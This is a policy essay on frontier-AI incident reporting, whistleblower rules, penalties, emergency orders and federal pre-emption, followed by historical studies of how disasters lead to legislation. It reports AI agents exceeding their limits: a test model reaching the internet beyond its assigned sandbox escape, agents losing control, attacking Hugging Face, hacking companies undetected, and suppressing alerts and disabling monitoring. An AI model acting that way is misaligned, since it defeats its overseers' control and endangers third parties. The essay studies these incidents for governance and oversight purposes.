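A near miss is an event that did little harm but could have done a lot. KQED describes a possible example: a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way to reach the wider internet. SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the researcher had asked for the escape. Other developers would still want to know about the extra step before running a similar test.

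A 1974 crash showed the value of near-miss reports in aviation. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then shares the lessons with the whole industry. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report within ten days, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Pilots,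 air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have filed more than two million reports.

This is good evidence that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient and have something to gain. It is weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft, training and traffic control improved over the same decades. The reports are also voluntary, so counting them does not show how common a problem is.

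California has not copied the most useful parts of the aviation system. SB 53 does not include other developers among the bodies that may receive incident reports. If one company reported that its agents had escaped from a widely used type of test environment, its rivals might keep using the same type while the report remained confidential. The state could issue a warning without naming the company, but SB 53 does not require it to.

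SB 53 also offers developers nothing in return for reporting. A report may lead to an investigation of whether the company broke its own safety framework, which gives the company a reason to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. The state could waive penalties for near misses that are reported promptly. The waiver would need to exclude deliberate or repeated violations, or a large company could use reports to avoid penalties for careless work.

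### Too many reports or too few

If the definition of an incident is too wide, officials may miss the serious ones among the minor ones. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and its monitoring flags one in 10,000 as a possible loss of control. That is 100 cases a day, or 36,500 a year. At half an hour each, reviewing one developer's cases would take about ten full-time officials. In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues include how to triage incident information among the choices California must make early. One solution would be to require immediate reports of serious events and a monthly count of minor ones, with a few examples.

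Under-reporting is harder to fix because a developer can report only what it notices. The executive order mentions AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look for one. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but each developer decides how closely to watch its models. AB 1's embedded evaluators could help because they might notice an incident that the developer missed or chose not to investigate.

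### Whistleblowers

An employee may also tell the government about a danger the company has not reported. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

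The second ground does not require that anyone was hurt. If an OpenAI safety engineer had noticed the agents' message board in July and reasonably concluded that it pointed to a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would have protected the engineer for telling the Attorney General, even if OpenAI had no duty to report.

An engineer on a product team who found the same message board would probably not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law. Legislators also removed contractors, who can include professional model testers, from SB 53's protections.

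Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on any investigation and share the concerns quarterly with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees because a company is unlikely to admit dismissing someone for raising safety concerns. AB 1 would strengthen these protections, according to Bauer-Kahan's office.

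From 2027 the Attorney General will send the Legislature a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblower reports, separate from the summary of incidents. If employees report many dangers in a year when companies report no incidents, legislators will have reason to suspect that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies are not reporting all of them.

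## Penalties, emergency orders and federal pre-emption

Reports, audits and whistleblowers can reveal that a developer has broken a rule. Whether the developer obeys the rule next time depends partly on the penalty, and the fines in the state laws are tiny compared with what the leading developers earn.

### Who enforces each law

| Instrument | Who can seek or impose penalties | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
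| California SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |

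The Illinois Attorney General can also seek civil penalties. In California the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can collect it. A hospital harmed by a developer's breach could sue for negligence, but not for the penalties in SB 53. The bill lost liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to San Francisco Public Press.

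The U.S. House bill would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a developer that published no safety framework for 90 days could owe $90 million. It would also penalise small frontier developers, which the state penalty clauses don't. State attorneys general could sue under the bill, but a later federal case over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. A federal administration that disliked a state's case could therefore take it over and settle for less.

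The bill's penalty clause for very large developers appears to contain a mistake. Its list of subsections that carry a fine omits the duties to keep assessment records and to show officials the unredacted report, but includes the subsection on how state attorneys general opt in, which a developer could hardly violate. Unless Congress corrects the list, officials would have to ask a court to order compliance with the omitted duties.

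In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. It can fine developers for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, or for refusing to provide information or access to a model. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, so a fine within the first four months would have been unusually quick. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

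New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so its new office in the Department of Financial Services has had no developers to supervise yet.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would gain from the breach:

p × F > G

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. New York's maximum penalty of $3 million equals about 23 minutes of that revenue, and California's maximum of $1 million equals about eight minutes.

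Suppose a developer of that size releases its model two weeks early by skipping a safety test, and this raises its revenue over those two weeks by 1%, or $26 million. If computing and other costs take up half of that, the gain is $13 million. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $52 million to deter the company. California could allege a second violation if the company falsely claimed to have run the test, but two fines of $1 million would be well below the gain even if the state caught every breach.

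The EU's maximum fine is large enough to outweigh the $13 million gain from skipping a test. A company with $50 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, and even a 1% chance of paying that much would outweigh the gain. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably impose much less for one skipped test. The maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, which understates the size of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, for example, was $1.4 billion, about a twelfth of its revenue in the same quarter a year later.

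The FRONTIER Act doesn't settle whether skipping a test is a single violation or a continuing one, so the maximum penalty would depend on how a court counted the days. If the violation continues until the company runs the test, the maximum would pass $52 million on the 53rd day. If it happens once, on the day of release, the maximum is $1 million.

Auditors and embedded evaluators can make violations more likely to be detected, but they can't make a fine deter violations if it is smaller than the gain from breaking the law. California's and New York's fines are better understood as a way to establish publicly that a company broke the law. That finding may lead to consequences that cost the company much more than the fine.

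### Costs beyond the fine

A court order can hurt a developer more than a fine, because a judge can require a company to change how it tests models and punish it for contempt if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General seek such orders for any breach of its transparency and reporting rules. These orders matter most for registration, where the fine is only $10,000 a day. A year of those fines would total $3.65 million, or about 28 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. An unregistered company could treat the fines as a business expense, but it couldn't lawfully ignore an order to stop operating its models.

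Companies also face lawsuits from people they harm and, if their shares are publicly traded, from investors they misled about safety. These suits can cost a company far more than the state fines. However, the injured person must usually prove that the company's conduct caused the loss, which may be difficult when the harm involves an AI agent, a criminal user and a victim with poor security. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, in which case damages above the company's worth add no deterrence.

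A company with a damaged reputation can lose customers, staff and government contracts. These losses are hard to predict, partly because customers may have no safer alternative that is equally capable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows how much a state can attempt without relying on SB 53's fines. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, and impose civil penalties.

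The suit rests partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a great many violations, and 400 would match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

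The other legal basis is public nuisance, the rule against conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. California local governments used it against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI could argue that no nuisance remains for the court to end, because the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, while the lead was still on the walls of people's homes. The California Attorney General describes a continuing danger, alleging in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

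If the allegations are right, they also show how low the chance of detection can be. The complaint cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state struggles to get records after a widely known attack, it may have little chance of discovering one that hasn't been made public.

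OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told AP that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Boone also reports that Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This gives companies a reason not to volunteer such facts, since they may be used as evidence against them.

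Bonta is also seeking new powers. His department is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. According to Mowshowitz, it co-sponsors bills only a handful of times a year.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

A lawsuit can take years, which is too slow if a model is attacking hospitals. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

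The bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act as soon as such a risk exists, even if any disaster is years away. A court might give more weight to the word "imminent", which suggests a disaster about to happen.

An order could apply to a whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could let hospitals keep using a model while shutting off its coding agents, or permit its use once the developer had added a particular safeguard. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model. It would do little about weights the developer had already published, because it would not bind people who had downloaded them independently.

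The process has two stages. The Secretary first issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless there is no time. Suppose the Secretary serves one on 1 March:

- The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing.
- If it applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April.
- If the Secretary issues a final order that day, it lasts until 9 July.
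- The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

A provisional order expires after at most 45 days. In this example, the developer could not challenge it in court for 40 days, except by claiming that the emergency power was unconstitutional. If the suspended model brought in a third of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, those 40 days would cost the company about $2.5 billion, far more than any fine in the state laws. The threat of an order may therefore be the bill's strongest deterrent, but an order issued by mistake would cost the developer just as much.

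After a final order, the developer could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to move quickly, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". To apply the last two terms, the judge would mainly check whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation. Judges often defer to officials on technical questions, and would probably defer more readily where national security was involved.

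The bill has some useful checks. The Secretary must explain final orders in writing, publish them with any necessary redactions, and send every emergency order to Congress within three days. At the hearing, the government must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, runs that hearing. The Secretary must consult the department's AI security chief but doesn't need the chief's agreement. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one.

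A company that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day. That is about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue, so a large developer could afford to pay it for some time. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which managers would be much less willing to risk than a company fine.

The bill would also make these orders the only way federal officials, including the President, could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 officials used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without giving specific reasons. The bill might require them to give reasons next time, but they could avoid that requirement by citing another ground, such as espionage.

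### California's shutdown power

Governor Newsom has moved towards a state shutdown power since vetoing SB 1047. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the governor's September order revived that bill's "kill switch" idea. SB 1047 would have required developers to build the switch, and AB 1 would let the state order a suspension. The two complement each other because a suspension order achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out.

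California's Office of Emergency Services could also use these orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The power to obtain information might be used more often than the power to contain incidents. With it, the state could have demanded logs within hours of the Hugging Face attack instead of arguing over subpoenas for months.

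Bauer-Kahan's summary gives no time limit for these orders. A California court can generally review a state agency's decision, but a developer would want to know how soon, and whether the suspension would continue in the meantime. The federal bill's 45-day and 90-day limits would be sensible to copy. The state would also need staff who could judge a technical emergency quickly, which is another reason to have evaluators inside the company beforehand.

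### What federal law would displace

The federal FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on what AI developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them, and which incidents they report to governments. States could not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas.

"New" here could mean laws passed after the federal one, in which case SB 53 would stay in force, or any requirement beyond the federal ones, in which case much of SB 53 would be pre-empted. The second reading fits the sponsors' stated purpose better. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

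On that reading, the bill would also leave a gap in coverage. It does not delay the displacement of state laws, but it would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before the federal rules began. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

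AB 1's embedded evaluators would almost certainly count as outside auditing. Its emergency orders and required risk assessments might survive, as might SB 27's limits on computing for AI research, because none of these is clearly a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. Developers could still argue that such rules obstruct the purpose of the federal law, which is another ground on which courts set state laws aside.

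The Great American AI Act draft would go further by banning state laws about model development for three years. According to Newsweek, it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and control. SB 27 would be an obvious candidate for pre-emption. Three years is also a long time if, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, AI matches the best human researchers in 2027.

Both approaches would leave states some power. The FRONTIER Act leaves in place general laws that don't target AI developers, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI.

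### One national rule or many

Developers train a model once and offer it throughout the country. If one state requires an incident report within 24 hours and another allows 15 days, a careful company will meet the shorter deadline everywhere. The strictest large state can therefore set policy for people who cannot vote there. Federal officials also have access to classified tests and foreign intelligence that states lack. California accepted the case for uniform rules within its own borders when it passed SB 53, which stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

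The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions, and a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will usually satisfy all three. A patchwork of differing state rules is therefore still largely a prediction, though AB 1 could change that by adding duties the other states lack.

The main argument for state laws is that the states have acted. The Governor of California justified the state's record by pointing to "inaction by Congress". State laws also let legislators compare approaches, such as Illinois's audits with California's reliance on disclosure, and they add enforcers who may act when federal officials won't. Representative Suhas Subramanyan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, called it "only the first step", which is a good reason to pass it but a poor one for preventing states from going further.

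Congress could instead set a minimum and let states exceed it, as it often does in environmental law. This would protect people in states with no law of their own but would not give developers the single rule they want.

Illinois offers another compromise by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own requirements, so developers would not have to do the same work twice. If Congress later weakened or repealed the federal law, the Illinois duties would apply again without a new vote. California's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal rule as a substitute, but only for incident reporting.

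Deciding what counts as equivalent is difficult. As drafted, the FRONTIER Act might not qualify in Illinois, because its compliance audit doesn't cover incident reporting. A strict test of equivalence protects the state's standards but gives companies less relief from duplicate work.

### Constitutional objections

The closest court rulings concern other subjects, so they give only a rough idea of how judges would treat frontier AI laws.

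The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. It also found that the state probably could not make online businesses assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content. AI developers could argue that requiring a safety framework likewise forces them to give opinions on a disputed subject. But judges more readily accept requirements to disclose facts about a product, and a test of whether a model can help make nerve agents is closer to a chemical safety report than to an opinion on hate speech. Vague duties to discuss risk seem more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than duties to publish test results.

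Stopping a company from publishing a model's weights raises a different speech problem. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, so a developer might call an emergency order a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. The government would answer that it was restricting what the model does. That argument is more convincing when the order stops a running agent than when it blocks the release of weights.

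Developers can also object that one state is regulating the whole country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The ruling helps California defend rules for models sold to Californians, but an order to stop training a model in a Texas data centre, before anyone in California had used it, would be harder to defend.

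Emergency orders also raise a question of fair procedure, because the developer may lose its business before it gets a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt work at dangerous mines immediately and gave the operators a prompt review afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows a similar pattern, but a company could object that 40 days is not prompt when the suspension costs it tens of millions of dollars a day.

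The Trump administration cannot repeal state AI laws by executive order. Until Congress displaces those laws, the administration's task force against them must persuade judges that they violate the Constitution or conflict with existing federal law.

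## How incidents lead to legislation: theory and historical record

Congress has not decided whether to displace the state AI laws, build on them or do nothing, and a serious incident could change what it is willing to pass. Political scientists explain such changes in three main ways.

### Kingdon: problems, proposals and politics

In the late 1970s John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three processes that run largely independently. Officials come to see certain conditions as problems because of a statistic, a complaint or a disaster. Specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work on proposals, often for years before there is much demand for them. Political conditions change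 through elections, new committee chairs and swings in public mood.

A law becomes possible when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. Someone usually has to connect the three, and he called the people who put their time and reputation into doing so policy entrepreneurs.

Kingdon thought that a disaster mattered most when it confirmed an existing worry or when a similar event followed, and that it was usually not enough by itself to change policy. He also thought that policy windows close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, key people leave their posts, or nobody has a workable proposal.

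His account predicts that a law will pass soon after an incident only if someone has already worked out a proposal and the people in power are receptive. Otherwise, even a terrible event would lead to little more than hearings.

### Birkland: why some disasters matter more

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using data that included news coverage and testimony to Congress. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his model, a disaster gets more political attention when it has more media coverage, does more damage, affects more people and brings more groups into the debate. Attitudes towards existing policy also matter.

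The effects differed by field. When witnesses at earthquake hearings were not discussing a particular earthquake, they talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. A community of seismologists and engineers wanted to prevent earthquake damage and brought proposals to Congress, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes at the time.

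Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field. Interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. After an oil spill, for example, the shipping company may blame one captain's mistake while environmental groups blame the whole industry's practices.

On this account, an incident is most likely to lead to preventive law where organised experts already want it. Where powerful groups disagree, the first result should be a dispute over what the incident means. Birkland's data are better evidence about attention than about legislation, because Congress can hold many hearings on a subject without passing a law.

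### Baumgartner and Jones: stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods and found that a small group of officials, companies and experts often controls a policy area for decades, helped by a favourable public image. Critics can break that control by changing the image, or by taking the dispute to a body less friendly to the group, such as a court or a different congressional committee. Once change begins, it speeds up as more people join in.

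This account predicts many years of very small changes and a few years of very large ones, with fewer moderate changes than if governments adjusted steadily to new problems. It does not predict when the large changes will come.

The decline of American nuclear power gives a reason to be careful about crediting a single event. It began before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, although many people date it from the accident. Press coverage had turned negative years earlier, critics had already found allies in the courts and Congress, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors.

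### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the safety, and that the law did not require safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

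FDA inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, so the victims had drunk less than six gallons between them. The FDA could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a bill to replace the old drug law. The FDA's history says that the bill languished for five years until public outcry over the deaths "propelled" it through Congress. Cavers, who had helped draft the first version, gives a less dramatic account in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Roughly five months after the law passed, he recalled that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The Senate had already approved the bill in March 1937, seven months before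 the first reports of deaths.

Cavers did not see much public pressure either. He found only one front-page story about the bill in the New York Times in five years, and it was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the lack of coverage largely on the press's fear of losing advertising. Even after the deaths, apple growers fought for months to make it easier to challenge limits on pesticide residues in court, and they partly succeeded.

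The deaths did change what the law contained. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore proposed a rule requiring companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it, which became part of the law President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. It is less certain that the deaths made the law pass sooner.

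### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries until it was withdrawn in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it.

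Senator Estes Kefauver had already introduced a drug bill in April 1961. It was largely about prices, and *Orphans in the Market* says it lacked enough support in the Senate. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. News of her role built public support for stricter regulation, according to *Food and drug administration’s critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. That October, Congress passed a heavily revised bill without most of the provisions on price competition. The bill required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and it gave the FDA control over how they tested drugs on people.

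The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. The new controls on trials fitted the problem better, since the company seeking approval had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors under the loose rules for experimental drugs. Congress had adapted an existing bill written to solve a different problem, which is roughly what one would expect from Kingdon's account.

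The case also shows that a country can legislate after a disaster that happened mostly abroad. Kelsey's refusal showed Americans clearly what they had narrowly avoided.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars, and thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. Regulators had tried in 2000 to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, but settled for weaker rules.

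The first response was modest. In April 2002 the House voted 334 to 90 to pass a bill by Representative Michael Oxley. It would have created a new body to regulate accountants and banned some consulting, but left out the corporate governance changes that Democrats wanted, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*.

Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stronger bill. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee only because another senator had left the Republican Party in 2001, giving the Democrats control of the Senate. The previous chairman, Phil Gramm, favoured deregulation, and his wife sat on Enron's board. Even as chairman, Sarbanes faced so many Republican amendments that he had to withdraw his bill, according to the SEC Historical Society, but he tried again in early June.

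On 25 June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had concealed $3.8 billion in expenses. Share prices were falling and congressional elections were months away. On 25 July the House passed the final version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate passed it by 99 to 0, within four and a half hours of each other (Nelson 2022, *SEC Historical Society panel discusses the making of a corporate governance law*). The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. It also required companies to disclose weaknesses in their internal controls and auditors to attest to those disclosures (Open Casebook, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*).

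The SEC Historical Society concludes that if the scandals had ended with Enron, the weaker Oxley bill would probably have been the basis for reform. This is good evidence for Kingdon's point about second events, because the April vote shows what the House wanted before WorldCom. But the Democratic Senate might have insisted on a stronger law even without WorldCom, so it is uncertain how much difference the second scandal made.

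### The Boeing 737 MAX and the 2020 certification law

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying that the aircraft was safe.

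Congress had no reform bill ready when the first Boeing 737 MAX crashed. Less than four weeks earlier, it had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. After the crashes, a House committee investigated for about 18 months. Members introduced the main reform bills in 2020, and Congress attached the resulting Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to a large spending bill that President Trump signed on 27 December 2020.

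The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf, and it penalises supervisors who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also give the FAA information about critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input.

The window for legislation stayed open unusually long, likely in part because American regulators kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The grounding gave journalists a reason to keep covering the story and left Boeing with an unresolved problem. Victims' families also attended hearings and lobbied members of Congress throughout.

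### The Equifax breach

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken personal information, including Social Security numbers. The breach affected about 147 million Americans. Members of Congress had been introducing bills on data security and breach notification since the mid-2000s and introduced more after the breach, but none became a general data security law.

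Congress passed a narrow measure in May 2018 that let people freeze their credit files for free. But less than seven weeks after Equifax's announcement, the Senate had voted 51 to 50 to cancel a rule that would have made it easier for consumers to join class actions against financial companies.

Proposals and public anger were both present, so the most obvious missing element was political support. The party in power wanted less financial regulation. Legislators also disagreed about whether a single national standard should pre-empt the states' breach laws. Companies wanted it to, but many Democrats and state attorneys general feared it would be weaker.

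The harm was also hard to see. Someone whose identity was stolen in 2018 could rarely prove that the thief had used Equifax's data. No wave of fraud followed the breach, possibly in part because the motive was espionage. In 2020 federal prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. Equifax had agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million in a settlement, so the public could see the company facing consequences without a new law.

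Congress can pass a bill despite a dispute over pre-emption. For more than a decade it failed to pass a comprehensive oil-spill liability law, partly because members disagreed about displacing state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, and television showed dead seabirds and blackened beaches. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990 and let states keep stricter rules.

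### Comparing the cases

The table shows the time to enactment from the first event that became public and, where a later event raised the pressure on Congress, from that event too.

| Case | Proposal before the event | From first event to law | From later event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Bill since 1933 | 8 months | None |
| Thalidomide | Bill since 1961, mostly on prices | 10 months after withdrawal in Germany | Under 3 months after the Washington Post story |
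| Enron | Regulators' plan of 2000 to limit consulting | 8 months | 5 weeks after WorldCom's admission |
| Boeing 737 MAX | None | 26 months | 21 months after the second crash |
| Equifax | Bills since the mid-2000s | No general law | None |

The three laws that built on earlier proposals passed within a year of the first event, while the law without an earlier proposal took more than two years. This fits Kingdon's prediction. But the Boeing case shows that Congress can act without a ready proposal if attention lasts long enough. Having a ready proposal may also not be enough, as the Equifax case shows. The scale of the harm doesn't explain the difference either, since Equifax affected far more people than any of the other cases.

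The last two columns also show how easily an author can make Congress look fast by choosing a late starting point. The window is five weeks if measured from WorldCom, eight months from Enron, and about two years from the regulators' failed plan.

### Why chosen cases mislead

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Most of the evidence comes from laws that passed, so it is little help in estimating how likely an incident is to lead to a law.

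Suppose 100 industries each have a serious accident and a new law follows in ten of them. A historian who starts with the ten laws will find an accident before every one and may conclude that accidents cause laws. But the chance of a law after an accident was only 10%. To find out whether accidents made laws more likely, the historian would also need to look at 100 similar industries that had no accident. If eight of those got a new law, the accidents raised the chance by two percentage points.

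Four of the five cases here are well known for the laws that followed, so they are a biased sample of incidents. Adding Equifax helps a little, but one failure to legislate cannot show how common such failures are. All five cases are also American, and legislatures in countries with stronger party discipline or fewer veto points may respond differently.

Another problem with Kingdon's theory is that it can explain any outcome after the fact. If a law passes, a researcher can say the window was open, and if it fails, the three processes are broad enough that the researcher can always find something missing. A fair test would record whether a bill existed, who controlled each chamber, and how united the opponents were before anyone knew the result. It would then check whether those conditions predicted which bills passed.

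### What larger studies have found

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues compared 85 countries without selecting them by outcome. They used a database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards since 1970. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers measured how much the average scores changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and checked whether countries improved more if their disasters in the first period had been unusually frequent or severe by their own past standards.

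Countries hit harder by disasters did not report larger improvements in their scores. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Japan reported no change in its scores after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which also caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile, which had also suffered losses far above its average, reported one of the largest improvements.

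The result is a useful warning, but it does not apply directly to industrial accidents, because a flood has no manufacturer for legislators to regulate. The scores measure general preparedness, so a country could pass an important law without changing its score much. Officials also scored their own governments. Countries with high scores had less room to improve, but adjusting for this did not change the result. Other researchers using similar data have found some links between disasters and progress, so the question remains open.

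Poliquin, a researcher at UCLA, and two co-authors studied more than 20,000 firearm bills that American state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which nearly 3,200 became law. They found that a mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in that state over the following year. After a shooting, Republican legislatures enacted more laws that loosened gun restrictions, but the researchers found no significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures enacted.

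Incidents can therefore make legislators more active without making stricter rules more likely. Each side already has an explanation and a remedy, and the majority passes the remedy it preferred before the event. The Senate's vote on class actions after the Equifax breach is consistent with this.

### How long attention lasts

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which a dramatic event alarms the public and creates enthusiasm for quick action. People then learn how much a solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to another problem. Downs thought this could happen even when the original problem had not improved.

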